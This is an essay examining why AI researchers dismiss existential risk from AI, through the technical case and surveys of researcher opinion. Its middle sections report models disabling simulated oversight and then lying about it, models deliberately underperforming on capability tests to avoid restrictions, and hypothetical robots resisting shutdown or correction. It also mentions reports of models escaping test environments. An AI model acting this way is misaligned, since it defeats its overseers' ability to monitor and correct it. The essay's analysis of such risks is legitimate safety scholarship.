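# Why AI researchers dismiss safety concerns: media hype and knowledge of the technical risk literature

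## What does it mean to dismiss AI risk, and what is the technical case?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers study it as part of AI safety, the field that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and they worry mainly about systems that act against their developers' intentions. Some prominent AI researchers consider the risk urgent, but many of their colleagues give it little weight.

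In the April 2023 New Scientist article *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, the computer scientist David Krueger says the main reasons are "cultural and historical". In the print version, *Facing AI extinction*, he recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry. Ten years in the field persuaded him otherwise. By 2012, he writes, AI had gone through several cycles of hype that came to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and had turned to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were quick to dismiss them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction. Yet in Krueger's experience, AI researchers are themselves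 "often ignorant of arguments for AI x-risk" (existential risk).

People often add to this answer a guess that researchers who have not read the technical arguments know the danger from films and sensational headlines, and reject that version. The combined explanation is a testable hypothesis. If it holds, sceptical researchers should know the literature less well than worried ones do, and reading it should change a fair number of minds.

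Krueger's evidence comes from a decade of knowing his colleagues, and he is a party to the dispute. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger helped establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. When he wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* in January 2026, he was a professor in Montreal and was running Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to help society confront the risks of AI. This doesn't make him wrong, but people with a cause tend to suspect that their opponents haven't read the literature, so his impression needs an outside check.

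### The technical case in four steps

In outline, the technical case for AI risk has four steps. Designers specify a goal imperfectly. A capable system then optimises what they wrote instead of what they meant. Almost any goal gives the system reason to resist shutdown and gain resources. People lose the ability to check the system's work, so they do not catch the error in time.

The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses a cleaning robot as its example. Suppose an office buys one whose makers score it by how little dirt its camera registers. The makers want a clean office, unbroken cups, papers that stay on the desks and air that staff can breathe, but the score measures only dirt on camera. The paper distinguishes two ways such a score can go wrong. Negative side effects are damage that the score leaves out, such as broken cups. Reward hacking is raising the score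 without doing the job, as when the robot covers its own camera so that it registers no dirt. The general difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend is called the alignment problem.

Omohundro, the computer scientist behind much of the early argument, thought part of this problem had a simple remedy. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, he describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increment the register. He says the problem goes away if the goal is defined by what should happen in the world. But developers of present-day systems can seldom train directly on what should happen in the world. They train on examples and on people's ratings, and a system can game a rating much as the robot can game its register. Bengio, Clare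 and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the research that drew on more than 100 experts, cite an experiment in which systems trained on human feedback became more persuasive to the people judging their answers, but no more often correct. They also describe a failure that can occur even when nothing is wrong with the score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Specialists call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system has learned the wrong general lesson from its training.

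A cleaning robot with a badly designed score does little harm if it only tries a few routes across the floor and picks the best. The harm grows with the power of the search. *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains why. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose that a stronger solvent helps the robot remove dirt slightly faster. The best-scoring plan then uses the strongest solvent in the building, because the score ignores the fumes. If solvent strength made no difference to the dirt, the score would favour no setting over any other.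 The problem arises when something the score omits helps, even a little, with something it counts.

Intelligence alone would not necessarily stop the robot from cleaning the office in this silly way. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which can serve any end. The robot might model its makers' wishes perfectly and still choose its actions by the dirt score. The thesis covers only whether such a system is possible. The argument that developers are likely to end up with one relies on the difficulty of specifying goals.

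A robot that is switched off removes no dirt. If it can predict the effects of its actions well enough to represent that fact, plans in which it stays on will score higher, and the same score that favours strong solvent will favour keeping people away from the off switch. Omohundro made this argument about a chess-playing robot in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he reduced it to a line of reasoning that he says his nine-year-old nephew can explain to friends. The reasoning also applies to other means of removing more dirt. More batteries and more robots remove more dirt, so the robot plans to acquire them. If a technician rewrites the score to include air quality, the robot will remove less dirt by the old measure, so it plans to prevent the rewrite. This matters because rewriting the score is how people would repair the original mistake.

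Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these raise the chance of achieving almost any goal. In his account, survival matters only as a means, and only to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge; people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do so. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, and he defined the drives as tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Philosophers still dispute how strong the thesis is, and one of them, Gallow, has examined it using decision theory.

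All of this would matter less if people could watch the robot and correct it. But a manager cannot test every surface for residue after every pass, so she judges the floor by how it looks, and a robot trained on her judgements learns to produce floors that look clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the name scalable oversight to the problem of training a system when parts of its objective are impractical to evaluate often. The term now covers methods for supervising AI systems on any task that people cannot easily check. Bengio and colleagues describe one family of these methods, in which some AI systems oversee others. They also report that checking has become harder. Models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

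The steps depend on one another. If the robot's goal were perfectly specified, its protecting its off switch would be a nuisance and perhaps no worse. With perfect oversight, its makers would notice the solvent on the first day. The argument also needs a premise about capability, which the cleaning robot example tends to hide. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström states it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) as the claim that it is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the cognitive skills relevant to taking over the world, and that people could build it in the not-too-distant future. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the argument and still think the danger remote.

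In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that would enable one. They define loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The signs came from laboratory tests, in which models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about their actions. Deployed systems did not consistently show such capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that a system would also need a propensity to use these capabilities against human intentions, and people would have to deploy it somewhere with the access to do harm.

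That assessment is already somewhat out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, lists newer work on shutdown resistance, autonomous replication and highly autonomous agents in cyber operations. A month later, Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, restated the conclusion of the case just after joining the company's board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

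### The film version

The technical case for AI risk doesn't require a machine to become conscious or hate people, as it does in the popular version, where the machine then sets out to kill them. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and state that they are assuming nothing about subjective experience. Bostrom opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, about old pulp magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had wrongly assumed that the insects would share their tastes.

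People who warn about AI have worked hard to tell audiences that they do not mean *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected several of these disclaimers to dispute them. The journalist Kelsey Piper called the idea of robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Skluug points out that Skynet does not hate anybody. In the first film it classes all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew after they discuss disconnecting it, which would endanger the mission. Skluug argues that the films and the technical literature share a central concern,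 which is that people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and has different goals. Skluug thinks safety advocates who deny the resemblance are mostly afraid of sounding crazy.

The point about the plots seems right, but the films leave out the reason to expect any of this from an ordinary product. Skynet turns dangerous when it becomes self-aware. The films don't show an engineer writing a sensible-looking score that omits the air in the building, or a supervisor approving work she cannot check. Someone who knew AI risk only from films would know the conclusion and a fragment of the argument about off switches, but not the parts an engineer could examine.

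Someone who dismisses AI risk as "science fiction" may still have read the technical literature. Häggström recounts that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell used the phrase "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. Her opponents were Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, two of the best-known proponents of the technical case. Häggström considers the phrase a poor argument, since the moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920.

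### Four attitudes behind one word

"Dismissal" covers at least four attitudes. Krueger's explanation by ignorance fits only one of them well.

Unexamined dismissal is the rejection of AI risk by someone who has not encountered the technical arguments for it. It can be hard to spot. In the newsletter letter *Existential risk I don't get it*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng recalls that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings when deep learning rose about ten years earlier, and he sees merit in the observation that a moral panic follows each new technology. A person can make this argument from track record with or without knowing about instrumental convergence, so an observer cannot tell from the argument alone whether the person knows the technical case.

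Informed rejection means studying the arguments for AI risk and finding them unconvincing. In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a writer for Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project rejects the reasoning in Omohundro's paper, having found it through a Vox article. In this single case, press coverage led a sceptic to the technical literature, the reverse of what the hypothesis about headlines would suggest. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* grants a general superintelligence for the sake of argument, then sets out checkpoints that would still lie between it and human extinction. In the scholarly literature, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind the case for AI risk.

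It is hard to say whether Omohundro's own audiences dismissed his argument without examining it or rejected it on informed grounds. He had expected people to reply that they should work out how to design safe systems. Instead, he recalls, some stood up "red in the face" and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence, while others objected that the drives apply only to evolved systems, or only to systems built on logic. His account is hardly neutral, but it suggests that people can hear the argument from the person who devised it and remain unpersuaded.

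A researcher may also think the risk is possible but rank it below other problems, even after reading all of the literature. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, start from the premise that a global priority should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Schneier on Security, advises against dismissing "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand, and cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the dangers to come gradually enough for people to change course. Even the introduction to Krueger's article says that existential risk is more speculative than present concerns such as bias.

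Here, a sceptic is a researcher who thinks the existential risk is negligible, unfounded or not worth present effort, whether or not they have studied the arguments. This definition covers all the attitudes described so far. It excludes silence, because what people say in public may not match what they believe. Krueger conflated the two when he asked both why researchers downplay the risk and why more experts were not weighing in. Six weeks after Krueger's article appeared, Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed a one-sentence statement calling for the mitigation of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. Probably few of them had formed that view in those six weeks. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay addressed to people who are already worried, warns that listeners pick up on social cues and will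 treat the belief as shameful if the speaker does. Researchers who keep quiet out of shame are hard to distinguish from those who have never considered the risk.

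## How many AI researchers dismiss the risk?

Surveys can reach researchers who keep their views to themselves, but people have argued for ten years about how to read the results. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on when they expected superintelligence. Nearly all respondents said it would take more than 25 years or never happen, and he concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see it as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. Someone who expects it in forty years can still worry about it today. Later surveys included questions about danger, but much of the disagreement over how many researchers dismiss the risk still comes from people treating the answer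 to one question as the answer to another.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Katja Grace's *FAQ* (2025), her team writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading AI venues, describes the topic vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress") and pays people about $50 to answer. The team has kept the questions almost identical, so the rounds can be compared.

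The largest round took place in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that nearly every respondent estimated the chance of catastrophe twice. For one question, they assumed that somebody will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question had three randomly assigned versions, one of which named human inability to control AI as the cause and another of which set a limit of 100 years.

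| Question in the 2023 survey | Median answer | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, from any AI advance | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

In this table, the median is higher for people asked about losing control of AI (10%) than for those asked about an AI disaster of any kind (5%). These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster easier to picture, or perhaps the figures vary by a few points from one random group to the next. Either way, it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

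The forecasts of timing are even less reliable. Respondents to the same survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of outperforming them at every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly identical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap as an example of how strongly framing affects expert surveys.

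AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The team thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

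Opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median in fourteen months suggests. Respondents tend to pick round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half. In 2023 that share was about 47% across the three versions, weighted by the number of people who answered each, so a rise of four or five points was enough. The mean, which does not jump in this way, moved much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the general question as 16.2%, about two points below the 2024 figure. Worry has not risen steadily either. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who put at least 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

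People often shorten the result when they quote it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, gives the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But respondents' estimates also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 10% refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

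### How many respondents are sceptics?

Any count of researchers who dismiss the risk has to rely on proxies, because AI Impacts did not ask them whether they do. In its 2023 survey, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and about 30% did not want society to prioritise AI safety research more than it already did. After reading a summary of Russell's King Midas argument, 46% rated the problem it describes as less than "very important".

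None of these groups matches the sceptics as defined here. A researcher who gives a 3% chance of extinction may be very worried, and one who wants more safety research may be thinking of deepfakes. Allowing for this, sceptics seem to be a large minority of respondents. Many others may hold the milder view that the problem is real but can wait. More than half of respondents called Russell's problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

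Researchers appear less worried in other surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% of whom found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible. In a separate forecasting study from 2022, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave 0.38%. The questions differ in their deadlines and in what counts as a disaster, so these results do not contradict those from AI Impacts, but they make it hard to give a single figure for what AI researchers believe.

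The 2023 survey also suggests which part of the technical case researchers find weakest. The team asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Respondents were thus more willing to accept that designers will struggle to specify goals than that systems will seek power, the claim that instrumental convergence supports.

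Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Some 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". Most respondents therefore attributed these concerns largely to people misunderstanding the research, whereas Krueger complains that his colleagues do not know the arguments. The team suggests that respondents may have been thinking of the general public, in which case a researcher could give this answer and still respect the technical case.

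### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflected what researchers think. The survey included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand.

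Karanam, who coded most of the survey answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, the alignment and control of AI systems in 4.0%, and hype in 5.1%. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). She answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not" and calls the results a corrective to media hype about extinction.

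The 3.4% is a slightly narrow count because Karanam coded "disempowerment" separately, at 1.0%, while AI Impacts puts it in the same question as extinction. Together, existential risk, alignment and disempowerment total at most 8.4%, and probably a little less because some answers fell under more than one topic. That is still far below the 51% who gave AI Impacts a probability of at least 10%.

The same researcher could contribute to both results. She might think there is a 10% chance that AI will some day lead to extinction or something as bad, and be almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election in her country. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability, she would answer 10% and be counted in the 51%. If UCL asked what worries her most, she would write "fake videos", and Karanam would classify her answer as misinformation. People can easily worry more about something that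 is already happening than about a small chance of an enormous disaster at an unknown date.

Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, like those in UCL's, were much more concerned about misinformation than about rogue AI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. An open question asking for one main worry would not reveal that more than four in ten still considered each of those scenarios a serious concern.

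Asking experts to rate the severity of risks can produce a different ranking from asking which risks worry them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of risks in their own areas, then chose the three that worried them most from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top worries but twentieth for severity. No risk was a top worry for more than 26.8% of the experts. Because they could choose only three of the 24 risks, a low share for any one risk is weak evidence that few experts take it seriously.

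The cause of the disaster also matters. The general AI Impacts question covers every way AI could lead to extinction, including terrorists using it to engineer a virus. A researcher who fears that route would tell UCL that malicious use worries her most. In one of Karanam's examples of a malicious-use answer, the respondent fears what bad actors, armed forces and corporations will do with AI, but is not worried about a rogue machine like HAL 9000 or Skynet. This person plainly knew the film version of the risk, but the answer doesn't show whether he or she also knew the technical version.

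Karanam's title therefore claims more than her question can support. Her data are good evidence that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but poor evidence of how many dismiss the risk, because a person can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. The probabilities, though rough, are more useful for estimating how many dismiss it.

### Support for slowing down

Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. This is very probably the survey that the technology site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. The respondents were 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. According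 to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% said frontier development should slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

The first two figures add up to 54.9%. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 people at random from the whole field, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, which is too wide to establish a majority. When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems, so the 54.9% don't necessarily all fear a loss of control. Only 4.0% raised alignment and control in answer to UCL's open question, and part of the difference must come from Cybernews offering a short list that included misalignment.

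Outright dismissal was rare in this group. Only 7.8% told Cybernews it was not at all plausible that an AI system capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is close to the 41% who gave AI Impacts a similar answer in 2023 about the next 100 years.

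AI Impacts found less support for slowing down. In its December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said a slower rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 34% chose a faster rate and 29% the current one. The share who preferred "much slower" progress had risen from 5% in 2023 to 9%. Tech Brew (2025), apparently covering the UCL survey, reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

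Opinion may well have shifted by October 2026, after reports that frontier models had broken out of their test environments and hacked real companies. But Cybernews also surveyed a much smaller group and asked a different question, which covered only frontier systems and included a halt among the possible answers. A researcher who would welcome faster progress in medical AI could favor slowing down frontier AI without having changed their mind, so we can't tell from the surveys how large any shift was.

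### The dispute over the method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was questions that require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher believes. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk to a poll about how much to worry.

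Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair, but it applies to only one of the four questions about catastrophe, the one about long-run outcomes. The other three are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible can answer zero. Respondents gave slightly higher probabilities on these three questions. If the assumption inflated the results, the long-run question should have received the higher probabilities.

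Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part in the survey and regretted it. He objects that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This seems the better criticism, because two researchers who both answer 10% may agree on nothing else, and nobody asked them to defend the number. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still worth having, because people often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys show this to be false, even if every individual number is a guess.

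Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's existence. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team has little incentive to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias to thank the donor. This is a good answer to the charge that funders bought a result, but it does not address the subtler worry that researchers and funders who share an outlook will find the same questions natural to ask. The best protection against that is to publish the exact wording of the questions and try several versions, and the team has done both.

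Another doubt is that a person who considers extinction absurdly unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small number. Grace discusses an experiment in which researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. She is not persuaded that this explains her results. She argues that somebody who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that nobody would write 10% or more, as many of her respondents did, to mean "practically never". The experiment is also the only one of its kind, as far as she knows. Still, an effect that large would matter a great deal if other researchers reproduced it among AI experts.

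### Who answers, and who does not

The most serious problem for all of these figures is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. According to Grace, only 4% responded to the UCL survey.

Suppose that worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least 10%, are three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Take 1,000 researchers, of whom 258 are worried. If 21% of the worried ones respond and 7% of the other 742, the survey collects about 54 worried answers and 52 unworried ones. It then reports that 51% of respondents are worried, although the true share is about 26%. In general, if *s* is the worried share among respondents and worried people are *k* times as likely to answer, the true share *p* is

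*p* = *s* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*s*).

If 51% of respondents were worried, but worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share of worried researchers would be 34%. If they were 1.5 times as likely to respond, it would be 41%. If the others were instead 1.5 times as likely to respond as worried researchers, it would be 61%.

Nobody knows *k*, the ratio of the response rate among worried researchers to the rate among the rest. Commenters disagreed about it when AI Impacts posted its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One, lilly, noted that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and that researchers who find AI risk uninteresting may never have opened the survey. Another thought a factor of three was far too high, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI, which gave people no obvious reason to respond based on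 their views on risk. The largest differences the team found between demographic groups, such as junior and senior authors, were a factor of about 1.5. If views on risk matter no more than that, the 2024 survey implies that between 41% and 61% of the field gives at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. With a factor of three, the share would still be about a quarter.

In the Harvard study that borrowed the general AI Impacts question, the respondents were people who had come to a public event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event began was around 50%, compared with 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. The gap has several causes, since the respondents were not AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed. But strong self-selection by interest can evidently produce much higher answers.

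Grace reports that about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, as Dietterich did. Of those who answer at least one, 95% reach the end. So if sceptics are missing, most of them never saw a question about extinction. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined why they had done so. Only twelve replied, and two of those said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One feared that it would help the campaign to slow AI down. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common such objections are, but they confirm that Dietterich is not the only one who stays away on principle.

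Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she does not do extra work for strangers. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people keen to have their voices heard. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave for an extremely bad outcome. Her other complaint, that AI Impacts leaves out the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to answer, because researchers at those conferences may be more sceptical of extinction scenarios than the rest of the field, and nobody has asked them these questions in the same way.

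Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. In 2023 the team asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, which was for people with a particular interest in the topic. Those who had given it "a little" or "very little" thought put the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, the same as respondents overall. Committed safety advocates therefore can't be the cause of the 2023 headline figure, which rules out the most common version of the complaint. The survey still lacks the views of sceptics who never answered.

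People who had thought a great deal about the risk gave estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had barely thought about it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers dismiss the risk because they haven't engaged with it, which would predict a much larger gap. But perhaps some people considered the risk only because they were asked about it. Someone can also think about the risk without reading the technical literature, and Severin Field's survey and Vael Gates's interviews examine familiarity with that literature more directly.

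## How well do sceptical researchers know the technical literature?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of what AI researchers know about the technical case for safety concerns and what they think of it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rest were around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship programme where he then worked. Like Krueger, Field is not neutral. He thinks scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and compares it to scepticism about climate science, although he also warns against undue alarm.

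Respondents first rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short text, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on objections researchers raised in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

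| Concept | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all respondents | The same, academics | Know it fairly well or well, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% | 0% | not given |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | not given |
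| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% | not given |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | not given |

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. It is the most obscure item on the list, and a researcher could follow the whole technical case without it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and scalable oversight is better evidence of whether researchers know the case, because these terms refer to two of its four steps. Around six in ten respondents had at most heard of them.

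The abstract of this paper wrongly states that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. The 63% in the first column combines people who had never heard of it with those who had heard of it but knew nothing more, and Field does not separate the two groups. The other 37% knew it at least a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably a good deal more. Field repeats the error in his discussion and makes the same one about coherent extrapolated volition, which 8% knew well or fairly well and at least 23% had heard of.

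### Tools and agents

Field reports that the experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a "controllable tool" and tends to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other sees AI as an "uncontrollable agent", expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thinks technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to hold the tool view. Those who wanted it "soon" leaned slightly towards agreeing that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8).

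He found the camps by linking any two statements whose answers had a correlation of at least 0.25. This method groups statements rather than people, so it would give much the same picture if respondents were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most of them somewhere in the middle. The totals suggest a fair amount of overlap. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think the newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

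| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
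| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

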